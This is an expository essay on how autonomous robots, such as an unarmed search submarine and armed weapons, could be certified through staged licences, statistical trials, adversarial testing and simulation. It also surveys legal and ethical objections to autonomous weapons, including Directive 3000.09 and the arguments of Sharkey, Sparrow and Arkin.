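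This is more precise than a licence for "suburban use", because a regulator can measure p₁ street by street. The 93 per cent figure is only an illustration. It would be a poor standard for real deliveries, since up to 7 in 100 could end in a collision or never arrive. The calculation also covers only the hazard the designers modelled, so a drone could meet the limit on p₁ everywhere and still hit something else, such as a washing line.

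### Three licences for the submarine

The same method can apply to the search-and-sample submarine. The figures below are illustrative, but the arithmetic shows how much evidence each step would take.

| Licence | Permitted use and context | Evidence needed to widen it | Grounds for narrowing or withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed range | Search and sample with no other traffic; a boat nearby can order the submarine to surface | 300 staged approaches by a test vessel, all detected in time; 29 missions completed in a row | A missed approach, or a false report of success |
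| 2. Coastal waters | Missions with no more than five vessels expected; the submarine surfaces every hour to report | 2,900 encounters without a missed vessel; 59 missions completed in a row; supervised trials offshore | A missed vessel returns it to the closed range; heavier traffic than expected ends the mission |
| 3. Open sea | Two days out of contact, with up to 50 vessels expected | Separate trials for each new kind of water or traffic | A missed vessel, a breached constraint, or conditions outside those tested |

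Detecting all 300 staged approaches gives 95 per cent confidence that the submarine misses no more than 1 per cent of vessels like the test vessel. At a 1 per cent miss rate, the chance of missing at least one vessel is about 5 per cent over five encounters and about 40 per cent over 50. The second licence therefore limits the number of vessels, and the third requires the 2,900 encounters calculated earlier for 50-vessel missions. The licences also require runs of completed missions so that a submarine cannot qualify for the next licence by ending missions early. Completing 29 in a row gives 95 per cent confidence that it completes at least 90 per cent of such missions, and completing 59 in a row gives the same confidence for at least 95 per cent.

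At five encounters a mission, 2,900 encounters take 580 missions. One submarine sailing every day would need about 19 months. Ten with identical software could do it in about two months, which is an advantage over people, who each have to earn their own licence. But all ten would share any software fault. If the software changes during that time, the authority has to decide how much of the record still counts.

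This evidence requires comparing the submarine's log with an independent record, such as the positions ships broadcast by radio, because the log omits any vessel the submarine failed to detect. Small boats that don't broadcast their positions would need a separate check.

A rule that demands a perfect record is also stricter than it looks. A submarine that misses one vessel in 1,000, which is close to the standard, would have only about a 5.5 per cent chance of completing 2,900 encounters without a miss. One that misses one in 10,000 would have a 75 per cent chance. The authority could allow a few misses if it lengthened the trial, and it should investigate a miss before deciding how far to narrow the licence.

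Withdrawing the third licence might take two days to have any effect, because nobody can reach the submarine until it surfaces, whereas a police officer can stop a driver whose licence has lapsed. The submarine would therefore need the kind of self-check that Fisher and colleagues propose, so that it could end the mission itself when conditions fell outside its licence.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States already has an approval process for some autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies its strictest procedure to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The latest confirmed version is dated 25 January 2023 and replaced the November 2012 original. It is unclear whether the directive has changed since. A December 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees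 about any change within 30 days.

The 2023 text requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The tests must show that the weapon works as intended and completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for further instructions. Its design must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that does not require a person to approve every attack.

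Senior officials review such a weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before it enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Lawyers also review it at both points. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal one.

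The directive resembles dynamic certification in that a weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially from those already approved. But it has no graded series of duties in which a weapon is given wider authority based on its record. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes closer, since it recommends repeated testing in which evidence accumulates and validation continues.

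Many robots fall outside the review. It doesn't cover the unarmed submarine. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt, so even the naval group's pirate mission might not need review. Certain defences that people supervise are also exempt, such as those that protect a ship against attacks too fast for its crew to counter.

No public list shows which weapons have passed or failed the review, so outsiders cannot tell how strict it is in practice. A December 2024 law requires regular reports to Congress until 2029 on approvals and deployments, so legislators may be able to judge this better than the public.

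### Whether a robot generalises as a person does

A driving examiner sees a candidate handle a few junctions and perhaps one careless cyclist, but the licence covers thousands of situations that the test left out. This works reasonably well because people who can handle the tested situations can usually handle related ones. They have known since childhood what a cyclist is and that children run after balls. The examiner can take this common knowledge for granted and test only the small skill that driving adds to it.

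A robot may have passed the sample without any of that knowledge. The helicopter avoided every equipment case at Quantico, but it could not tell a tumbleweed from a hazard, or sandbags laid out as a marker from sandbags in the way. Any Marine could have done both without training. The helicopter's 33 good landings were sound evidence that it could land on prepared fields in Virginia, but poor evidence of how it would perform in the desert. Such failures are harder to foresee in robots with learned components, because nobody can read the limits of those components from a list of rules. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that opaque software and AI lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

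Supporters of licensing can answer that they don't rely on human-like generalisation, because each licence covers only conditions like those already tested. This is the main strength of the staged approach, but someone has to decide which conditions count as alike. Suppose the submarine's detector learned to recognise vessels by engine noise and passed all 300 approaches by a motor boat. The licence would refer to "vessels", but the detector would miss the first sailing yacht. Testers who thought of yachts would include one, but they wouldn't test for differences that affect the robot's behaviour and would never occur to a person.

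Examiners could test for this directly. Tate and colleagues observe that responding appropriately to unforeseen situations is an important sign that a human trainee has really learned, and they want the same evidence from machines. An independent team could prepare surprises that the developers had never seen, such as a yacht under sail, a raft of logs or a ship towing a barge on a long cable. If the submarine handled 60 of them without a failure, the authority could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail fewer than 5 per cent of surprises of the kind the team invents, though the sea may produce other kinds. The developers would learn from each examination, so the team would need new surprises every time.

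People also generalise imperfectly, and licensing allows for this. The Navy does not let new pilots use its automatic carrier landing system, and bus drivers need a separate licence. Flights from 2018 do not show how a newer robot would do, since a better vision system might recognise both the tumbleweed and the sandbags. Testers can find out whether a robot's success at one duty predicts success at a related one by recording how it performs the first time it enters each new set of conditions. If it repeatedly does as well there as in the conditions it had already passed, an authority would have some reason to take larger steps between licences. Until the authority has such a record, it should treat each new duty as though the robot had never been licensed for anything.

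## The case against relying on such certificates

Sceptics think that for some duties no record would ever be good enough. Most of them are writing about weapons, and they make two claims that are easily confused. The first is that nobody can certify that a robot will keep its constraints, and the second is that people should not use a robot even if its certificate is sound. Better tests could refute the first claim but would hardly affect the second, which concerns what people owe each other in war.

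### Constraints that need judgement

A robot can measure whether it is 1,000 metres from a ship, but nobody has a comparable measurement for two constraints in the laws of war, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires armed forces to attack only combatants and military targets. Proportionality forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage.

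The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, argues that robots lack three things they would need to apply the principle of distinction between civilians and combatants. Their sensors may establish that something is human, but little else. Programmers have no usable definition of a civilian, because the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Robots also lack the common sense and battlefield awareness to make up for the missing definition. Machine vision has improved greatly since 2012, so the point about sensors has weakened most. The missing definition is a more durable problem because better sensors would not provide one.

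Sharkey's example is the Israeli Harpy, a weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal. It checks the signal against a database and dives on any radar that is not friendly, but it cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), raised the same concern during UN talks in November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. He added that a combatant may surrender or be wounded after the weapon is activated but before it fires. The law then protects that person, but the weapon may not detect the change.

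Sharkey separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to do the least harm, and the US military already has software for this, called bugsplat. In his example, using a different bomb means that 50 children at a school near the target are killed instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which requires weighing the children's lives against a military advantage when the two have no common unit.

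A tester has to know the right answer to mark the robot's answer. An authority could ask a panel of experienced officers to judge each case, but where they disagreed, the score would measure only how often the robot agreed with the majority. Still, armed forces approve officers to make these judgements without a formula, so the lack of one cannot by itself rule out approving a robot. Without a formula, approval depends on inferring from past cases how the officer or robot will judge new ones, and that inference is much better founded for people.

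Governments have not agreed on a test either. In September 2025, delegates to the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

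On 21 November 2026, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the experts two years to develop an international instrument. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that possibility was "still open" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Three days later, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026).

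Defenders of autonomy can accept much of this and propose using robots only where the constraint can be measured. Gisel himself considers the risks relatively limited when a warship's defences fire automatically at incoming missiles on the high seas. The missiles have identifiable signatures, and the crew supervises the system without approving each shot.

Elsewhere, a person can make the judgement. One example, from an article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, is an armed South Korean robot that watches the demilitarised zone. It allegedly has an autonomous mode, but reportedly uses force only after consulting its human supervisors. According to the article, a commander might instead assess a weapon's possible engagements before authorising its use.

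A submerged submarine cannot ask permission, so it would have to rely on the advance assessment, which goes out of date. A commander who approves attacks in a stretch of sea has a fair idea of what will be there for the next hour, but not for the next two days. A certificate for an armed robot could therefore limit the time between the commander's assessment and the robot's last permitted attack. This would reduce Gisel's problem but not remove it, because people can surrender in seconds.

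### More situations than anyone can test

Even when a constraint is measurable, a robot may meet more situations than anyone can test. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) call this the state-space explosion in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses. An advanced robot's behaviour depends on its current inputs, memory, mission and available actions. In their view, these combine in so many ways that testers cannot cover even a representative sample.

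The number of possible cases grows quickly when the submarine's behavior depends on its memory. Suppose ten features of an encounter, such as wave height and type of ship, can each take five values. That gives about 9.8 million possible encounters. If the submarine's response also depends on its previous two encounters, there are about 9 × 10²⁰ possible sequences of three encounters.

A pollster can learn about millions of voters from 1,000 of them by drawing names at random from a known population. Testers cannot sample the submarine's future encounters this way, because nobody has a list of them. Suppose its detector misses 0.1 per cent of vessels in dry weather and 5 per cent in heavy rain. If one test encounter in 50 is in heavy rain, testers will measure a miss rate of about 0.2 per cent. On a mission where half the encounters are in heavy rain, the same submarine will miss about 2.6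 per cent. Testers who knew that rain mattered would report the two rates separately, but they cannot do this for a condition they have not thought of.

Abrupt changes in behaviour also make certification harder. Engineers who know that a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes can infer that it holds 15, but a complex decision program may respond correctly to two similar scenes and wrongly to one that lies between them.

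Sparrow and colleagues do not conclude that approval is impossible. Ordinary testing still works for simple systems such as anti-lock brakes, which respond to a few easily understood measurements. Restricting a robot's operating conditions makes testing it more like testing these systems. If the submarine's licence fixed three of the ten features, for instance by allowing only calm, deep water with no ice, the number of encounters would fall from 9.8 million to about 78,000. But the submarine would then have to recognise when the water was no longer calm.

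For complex systems, the same report recommends examining what the robot perceived, what it inferred and why it chose its action. One of its examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. Early indications were that the car had detected the pedestrian but took no evasive action. The report appeared before investigators had finished, so its explanations are only possibilities.

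| Possible explanation | Location of the fault | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| The car took the pedestrian for a harmless object, such as a plastic bag | Perception | How it classifies objects |
| It misjudged where the pedestrian was relative to the road | Perception | How it locates objects |
| It expected the pedestrian to be out of the way in time | Reasoning | How it predicts movement |
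| It recognised the danger but left the response to the driver, because such alarms were so often false | Design | How the car and driver share the work |

A count of accidents per mile would not distinguish these faults. Records of the car's internal decisions might, and they could also reveal a fault that had not yet caused an accident.

Engineers already vouch for some failure rates that they could never measure directly. According to Sparrow and colleagues, the US military fields systems containing explosives or similar materials after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or even one in 10 million. Suppose an accidental explosion requires two safety catches to fail, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million uses, and testers need to measure only the rate for each catch. This method is harder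 to apply to robots because nobody has an equally clear account of how their decisions go wrong. According to the report, developing instruments to examine those decisions was still an open challenge in 2018.

### Opponents who look for the untested case

An opponent who learned about the submarine's detector would wait for heavy rain, when the submarine would miss 5 per cent of vessels instead of the average 0.2 per cent. If the opponent found a situation in which the detector always failed, they could create that situation on purpose, so its rarity in the tests would be no protection.

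Soldiers expect this sort of behaviour. Sharkey (2012) describes SWORDS, a small armed robot that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007. American special forces joked that it was a "Taliban Re-supply Vehicle", because fighters would hide until it had passed and then sneak up on it. As far as Sharkey could tell, the robots never saw action, so the joke is evidence only of what soldiers expected.

Opponents can exploit a constraint even if the robot always obeys it. Suppose the submarine has to search a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 metres while staying 1,000 metres from other vessels. An opponent could keep the submarine out of the whole rectangle by anchoring two fishing boats on its long centre line, one 750 metres from each end, because every point would then be within 800 metres of a boat.

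False signals like those in the naval group's hospital ship mission can also fool people, and no navy requires its officers to be immune to them. But a trick that works on one officer may fail on the next. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. A trick that defeats one submarine may therefore defeat the whole fleet until its developers change the software, and an authority would then have to check the new version.

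One response is adversarial testing, in which a team tries to make the robot fail. Directive 3000.09 already requires tests against adaptive opponents for the weapons it covers. The team should have the robot's software and a copy of its certificate, since a real opponent may capture or steal both. The team's report should state how much time and access it needed to defeat the robot. "Five specialists found no way to cause a breach in six months" is more informative than a pass, although an opponent with 50 specialists and two years might still find one.

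An authority can also withdraw approval once an opponent finds a weakness. This limits the damage only after somebody notices the first failure, and a successful deception may leave no sign that anything failed. If withdrawal were automatic, an opponent could ground the fleet by staging a single incident. The opponent would have less to gain if the authority suspended approval only for the affected duty.

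### Who answers for what the robot does

Suppose an aircraft controlled by AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, not because of a targeting error. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow (not the Institute's Sparrow) asks who should stand trial for this and finds a problem with every candidate.

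The programmers may have warned the military that the machine could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deployed it accepted that risk. If the machine learns from experience, it may also make choices that the programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

The commander is a more natural person to hold responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands off target, and Sparrow accepts the same rule for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks the rule becomes unfair when the machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then take the blame for decisions he did not control.

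Putting the machine on trial would make sense only if people could punish it, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. The suffering would have to be real enough that we would owe the machine compensation if it turned out to be innocent. In his view, no machine then existing or planned came close to having this capacity.

Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them like vermin. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

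A certificate of reliability does not meet this objection, because Sparrow's argument is about control. He points out that sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the commander would still not control the child, and the child would not be fully responsible. Similarly, a robot could pass every test of accuracy without giving its commander any more control over it.

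The naval group, by contrast, treats a robot as an inanimate object that follows its program and its operators' instructions, so only people can be responsible. In its view, anyone who decides to deploy a robot capable of lethal action is liable for what the robot then does, even if nobody foresaw it. Yet the group also holds that people are liable only for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen.

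These two positions are compatible if the operator should have foreseen something he missed, such as the effect of a distance limit on the recovery ship. They conflict if no reasonable person could have foreseen the outcome, because the operator would then be released under the group's premise but liable under its conclusion. Learned components make such cases more likely, because nobody can tell by inspecting them everything the robot might do.

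The group appeals to vicarious liability, the legal principle that can make an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit at work. This could settle who pays compensation, which an employer can owe without being personally at fault. But it is a poor basis for convicting someone of a war crime, because the court must decide whether that person deserves punishment.

A certificate can reduce the number of disputed cases. If it states that the detector misses one vessel in 1,000, an officer who sends the submarine has knowingly accepted that risk, much like the artillery officer. If the officer sends it into conditions that the certificate excludes, the officer is at fault. But nobody has knowingly accepted a kind of failure that the certificate does not mention and nobody could have anticipated, so Sparrow's question is still open for those failures.

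Others look to existing institutions to settle who is responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can do this. Lucas (2013), in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, points to laws that already cover recklessness and criminal negligence in the design, manufacture and use of unmanned systems. These are good answers when somebody has been careless, but in Sparrow's hard case everybody took reasonable care.

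A senior officer could also agree in advance to answer for anything the robot does. The officer could hardly call this unfair after volunteering, and the victims' families would know whom to hold responsible. But the officer would have no more control over the robot than before, so the families might reasonably feel that the officer's signed agreement did not explain what had happened.

Sparrow concedes that requiring a person to approve every use of lethal force would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term. He doubts that armed forces will keep to this rule, because combat may become too fast for human decisions and enemies will attack the communication links. He also accepts that the weapons of 2007 resembled other long-range weapons that can go astray. His argument is therefore weak against a robot that follows a short list of orders its operator has rehearsed, and becomes stronger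 as the robot makes more of its own choices.

### Whether a certified robot ought to be used

According to the naval group, the roboticist Ronald Arkin accepts Sparrow's premises but draws the opposite conclusion, that it would be unethical not to use a robot that makes lethal decisions more reliably than people do. Lucas turns this into a standard he calls the Arkin test, which requires a robot to demonstrably keep the laws of war at least as well as people performing similar tasks in similar circumstances. Wood (2025) is similarly hopeful and regards present-day autonomous weapons, despite their limitations, as a step towards less brutal warfare.

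Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 2 of every 1,000 engagements, and robots in 1. Over 10,000 engagements, soldiers would cause 20 such incidents and robots 10. Arkin's argument is based on the 10 incidents avoided, while Sparrow's is about the 10 that remain, for which it might be unfair to hold anyone responsible. More testing could not resolve this disagreement, because both sides could accept every figure.

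Testing is relevant to whether Arkin's condition holds. Sharkey objects that Arkin's proposed software relies on information from other systems that nobody had yet developed, and cannot by itself distinguish a wounded soldier from a baby. Arkin's test also requires reliable figures on how soldiers behave in similar circumstances, which are hard to collect in a war. If a detector can recognise civilians more reliably than soldiers can, it could warn soldiers instead of replacing them, at least where there is time and a working link. A fair comparison would include that arrangement.

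In the abstract of a later paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes to Arkin's side that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but he still argues that such targeting fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. The strongest form of his argument depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer, which the naval group would deny. Gisel's complaint that these weapons reduce human beings to data does not depend on that view. Both objections would apply even if the robot never attacked the wrong person.

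A comparison from Sharkey helps separate the engineering question from the moral one. The owner of a care home turns down the heating to save money, and residents suffer from hypothermia. The law then forces the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. The thermostat carries out a moral decision that people made. An engineer could certify that it keeps the temperature within one degree of its setting, but the certificate would be equally valid if somebody had set the thermostat dangerously low.

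An authority approving an armed robot should likewise record two decisions. Engineers can state how reliably the robot keeps its constraints and under what conditions. A named person with the power to refuse should then decide whether anyone may use it, and give reasons beyond the engineers' figures.

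## How much simulation can prove

Many of the figures for how reliably a robot keeps its constraints will come from simulation, whichever certification method engineers prefer. The naval group plans large-scale testing in simulation before a robot goes to sea. The Liverpool group checked its proofs against a flight simulator, and the designer of a monitor can simulate thousands of approaches to find any in which the backup acts too late.

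The main reason to test in simulation is that it takes far less time. Suppose a computer can simulate a two-day submarine mission 1,000 times faster than real time, or in under three minutes. A hundred such computers would finish 30,000 missions in about 14 hours, while one submarine would need 164 years at sea. Simulation also lets engineers repeat the same encounter after changing the software, and test how the submarine responds to a container ship on a collision course without endangering anyone. In *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs (2019), who work for QinetiQ, a British defence company that runs test ranges, add that operators can take part in simulated missions, so testers can look for problems of trust safely.

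### Thirty thousand clean runs

Suppose each simulated mission fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n missions all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

The 300 staged approaches and 2,900 encounters in the submarine's licences come from this formula. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

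*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives a bound on the failure rate that allows for some failed runs. The bound is the rate at which there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing as few failures as the runs produced. Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 runs if one fails, and about 78,000 if three fail. The formula uses only the number of runs and failures, so it is the same for simple and complicated robots. But each run must be a new random draw from the conditions that the certificate covers. Running one encounter 30,000 times with the same settings would count as a single run.

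The 95 per cent describes the test, not any particular robot. If developers submitted 100 robots that were all worse than the limit, no more than about five would be likely to pass by luck. A developer can also improve its odds by testing many versions and submitting the one with the best record. Vincent and colleagues show that with 20 versions, confidence in the bound for the submitted version can fall from 95 per cent to 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). Restoring 95 per cent confidence would take about 60,000 clean runs for each version. An authority therefore needs to know how many versions the developer tried, including those it abandoned.

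### A limit that more runs cannot lower

Thirty thousand clean runs bound only the failure rate in the simulator. Vincent and colleagues assume at first that the simulator matches reality exactly, which they accept is never true. They then add an allowance α, the most by which the real failure rate could exceed the simulated one:

real failure rate ≤ bound on simulated failure rate + α

If α is 1 percentage point, 30,000 clean runs show only that the real miss rate is below about 1.01 per cent. Three million clean runs would lower this limit to 1.0001 per cent, and no number of runs could bring it below 1 per cent. The submarine's open-sea licence requires evidence of a miss rate about a tenth of that.

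Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that α may be hard to specify. Estimating it by comparing simulated missions with real ones is circular when the simulated robot never fails, because showing that the real failure rate exceeds zero by at most 0.1 percentage points is the same as showing that it is at most 0.1 per cent. That takes about 3,000 missions at sea without a failure, which would establish the rate without the simulator.

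Engineers can do better by measuring the gap between simulator and robot in metres. In the method described in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), they choose starting positions and commands at random, try each in the simulator and on the robot, and record the largest difference. Suppose the largest difference over 300 of the submarine's manoeuvres is 40 metres. To keep the real submarine 1,000 metres from other vessels, the engineers could then require the simulated one to stay 1,040 metres away.

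This guarantee also follows the 3/n rule. If the difference stays within 40 metres in all 300 manoeuvres, there is 95 per cent confidence that it exceeds 40 metres in no more than 1 per cent of manoeuvres chosen the same way. But a measurement in metres is more useful to engineers than a count of failures, because it helps them set a safety margin. If the physics of the hull also gives no reason to expect a much larger difference, a margin of 200 metres would be a reasonable precaution.

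The gap between simulation and reality may also vary with what the robot is doing. A submarine's simulator might be accurate to 5 metres on a straight course and 60 metres in a tight turn. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) estimates a separate gap for each state and command. The chances of error add up across the quantities that describe the robot. If the estimates for two position coordinates, heading and speed each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are right is guaranteed to be at least 96 per cent.

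### Where the gap comes from

| Source | Example for the submarine | What engineers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Simulated sonar lacks the noise of real rain | Most of it, by comparing simulated data with recordings from the same waters |
| Physics | The simulated submarine turns too quickly | Most of it, with instruments aboard during sea trials |
| Other agents | Simulated fishing boats hold their course, but real crews come closer to look | Part of it, because ship tracks show how crews treat other vessels but not how they would treat an unfamiliar robot |
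| Choice of scenarios | Too few simulated encounters take place in heavy rain | Only the frequency of conditions that someone has thought to count |

Differences that look trivial to a person can greatly affect a robot's performance. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm and found that the simulator often predicted the arm's real performance badly. To find out why, the team had the real arm move real objects while its control program received simulated pictures. The results indicated that the pictures were the main source of error, and the team suspects details such as slightly different lighting or missing shadows between objects.

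A simulator that reproduces every encounter perfectly can still give the wrong result if the mix of scenarios is unrepresentative. If heavy rain is rarer in the simulated encounters than at sea, the simulation will understate how often the rain-sensitive detector described earlier misses vessels.

### Importance sampling and the search for failures

Most simulated encounters are uneventful, so engineers try to focus their runs on dangerous ones. Tate and colleagues recommend importance sampling, which simulates rare conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for the oversampling.

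Suppose drifting ice surrounds one vessel in 1,000, and the submarine misses 10 per cent of the vessels in ice and none elsewhere. Its overall miss rate is 1 in 10,000, so ordinary simulation would need a million encounters to produce about 100 misses. If engineers put ice in half of the encounters, 2,000 encounters would produce about as many. Ice is then 500 times as common in the simulation as at sea, so each miss counts as 1/500 of a miss. The 100 misses therefore count as 0.2, and 0.2 in 2,000 is the same 1 in 10,000.

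The correction depends on knowing how common ice is. If ice surrounds one vessel in 200, the real miss rate is five times the estimate. The 2,000 runs also do not establish that the submarine is reliable in open water. Only 1,000 of them are ice-free, and by the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without a miss cannot exclude a miss rate of 0.3 per cent, which is 30 times the total the engineers wanted to show. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to measure a known danger, but checking for unknown ones still takes 30,000 runs.

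A related method, splitting, divides a rare failure into stages. A ship might come within 5,000 metres undetected, then within 4,000, and so on. Engineers save each run that reaches a stage and start many new runs from that point. If there are four stages and one run in ten passes each one, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and a few hundred runs per stage give a fair estimate.

Engineers can also search for failures directly. A program might adjust the ship's speed, its bearing and the weather after each run to bring the ship closer to the submarine. If 50 of 1,000 runs end in a breach, that doesn't mean the failure rate is 5 per cent, because the program chose conditions that were likely to cause one. All 50 might involve the same combination of current and engine noise, which could occur weekly or once in a century. To estimate the failure rate, engineers would have to find out how often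 such conditions occur and then sample at random within them. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to a search that finds no breaches either, because the runs weren't chosen at random and may have missed the conditions that cause breaches.

Searching for a counterexample is still the quickest way to disprove a claim that a robot never does something. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) looked for unsafe behaviour in a two-armed robot. Their simulator is a video model, a neural network that generates what the robot's cameras would show as it moves. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors lying on the keyboard. The team found the same behaviour in a real robot with props. They needed that check because the simulator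 can also show things that could not happen. In one video, a new object appears while the gripper is handling another.

### The same policies in simulation and in reality

In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran the same robot control programs, called policies, in simulation and on real robot arms. Most of these policies are neural networks that follow instructions such as "put the banana in the box". Jain and colleagues built simulated copies of real scenes from short videos and used a physics program to calculate how objects move. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing physics simulators. *RoboWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) use simulators learned from video, as the Gemini team did.

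In the table, a correlation (r) of 1 means that simulated scores rise in a straight line with real ones. A rank correlation of 1 means that the simulator ranks the policies in the same order as real tests do, and zero means that its ranking doesn't help predict the real one.

| Study | Policies | Real-world trials | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 4 | 20 per policy in each of 6 scenes | r = 0.9 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
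| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | 5 | 1,115 in total, over 9 tasks | Mean rank correlations of 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators |
| Gemini Robotics Team | 8 | More than 1,600 in total, over 5 tasks | Accurate ranking on familiar tasks, but success rates too low |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | Scores from RoboArena, a real-world benchmark | r = 0.989, rank correlation 0.970 |
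| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 90 per policy | r = 0.983 |

Learned simulators have improved quickly. In June 2025, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, by Quevedo, Liang and Yang, reported that its simulator preserved the order of the policies but struggled to show realistic contact with objects. Later that year, Jain and colleagues tested an openly available video model that misrepresented contact so badly that it clearly misranked the policies. The two highest correlations in the table are from July and October 2026.

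But the October result comes from an easier test than a full simulation. The simulator received the first camera picture and the policy's whole sequence of actions, and predicted whether they would succeed. In a full simulation, the policy would choose each action based on the latest simulated picture, so a small error in one picture could change the policy's next action.

Simulated rankings were most clearly wrong when the researchers changed how a scene looked. *A Practical Recipe* reports a rank correlation of zero for one simulator, VLA-Arena, when lighting, contrast and blur varied. It ranked GR00T N1.7, the best policy on the real robot, fourth out of five, and π0-FAST, the worst, second. The same simulator ranked all five policies correctly when the researchers varied the wording of the instructions. Validating a simulator for one kind of change therefore provides little evidence that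 it is accurate for another.

LIBERO, a widely used benchmark, failed in a different way. The policies that Jain and colleagues tested ranged from poor to good on the real robot, but almost all of them scored between 90 and 95 per cent on LIBERO. An authority that saw only those scores could not have identified the poor policies.

Tests in the better physics simulators also required changing the policies. Jain and colleagues briefly retrained each policy on simulated pictures, because without this step the correlation was too low to rank the policies. In *A Practical Recipe*, similar retraining raised the best simulator's rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Retraining is reasonable for research, but for certification it means that the program that passes in simulation isn't the one that will control the robot, so someone has to show that the retraining didn't correct or hide a fault.

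The simulated failure rate can also be far from the real one even when the correlation is high. If it were always half the real rate, the correlation would be 1. The errors don't always go in the same direction. The Gemini team's simulator made policies look worse than they were, while both video models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier. That second comparison used only five real runs per policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that standard video models sometimes show a failed grasp as a success. On its fitted line, a policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time in the reference simulator would appear to succeed about 18 per cent of the time. The error relative to a real robot could be larger or smaller.

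The number of policies matters as much as the number of trials. With four policies, a correlation of 0.9 in a single scene is roughly consistent with a true value from −0.45 to almost 1. With eight policies and a correlation of 0.989, the lower limit is about 0.94. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulator against reality with only three policies on one task, and reported that two succeeded and one failed both in simulation and in reality. Even a larger comparison may not apply to a new policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that gets into new situations or exploits an error in the simulator.

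These studies are good evidence that simulation can help developers choose between policies, but they provide almost no evidence about rare failures. Even if all 1,600 of the Gemini team's real trials had succeeded, the failure rate could still have been as high as about 0.19 per cent. The simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds each.

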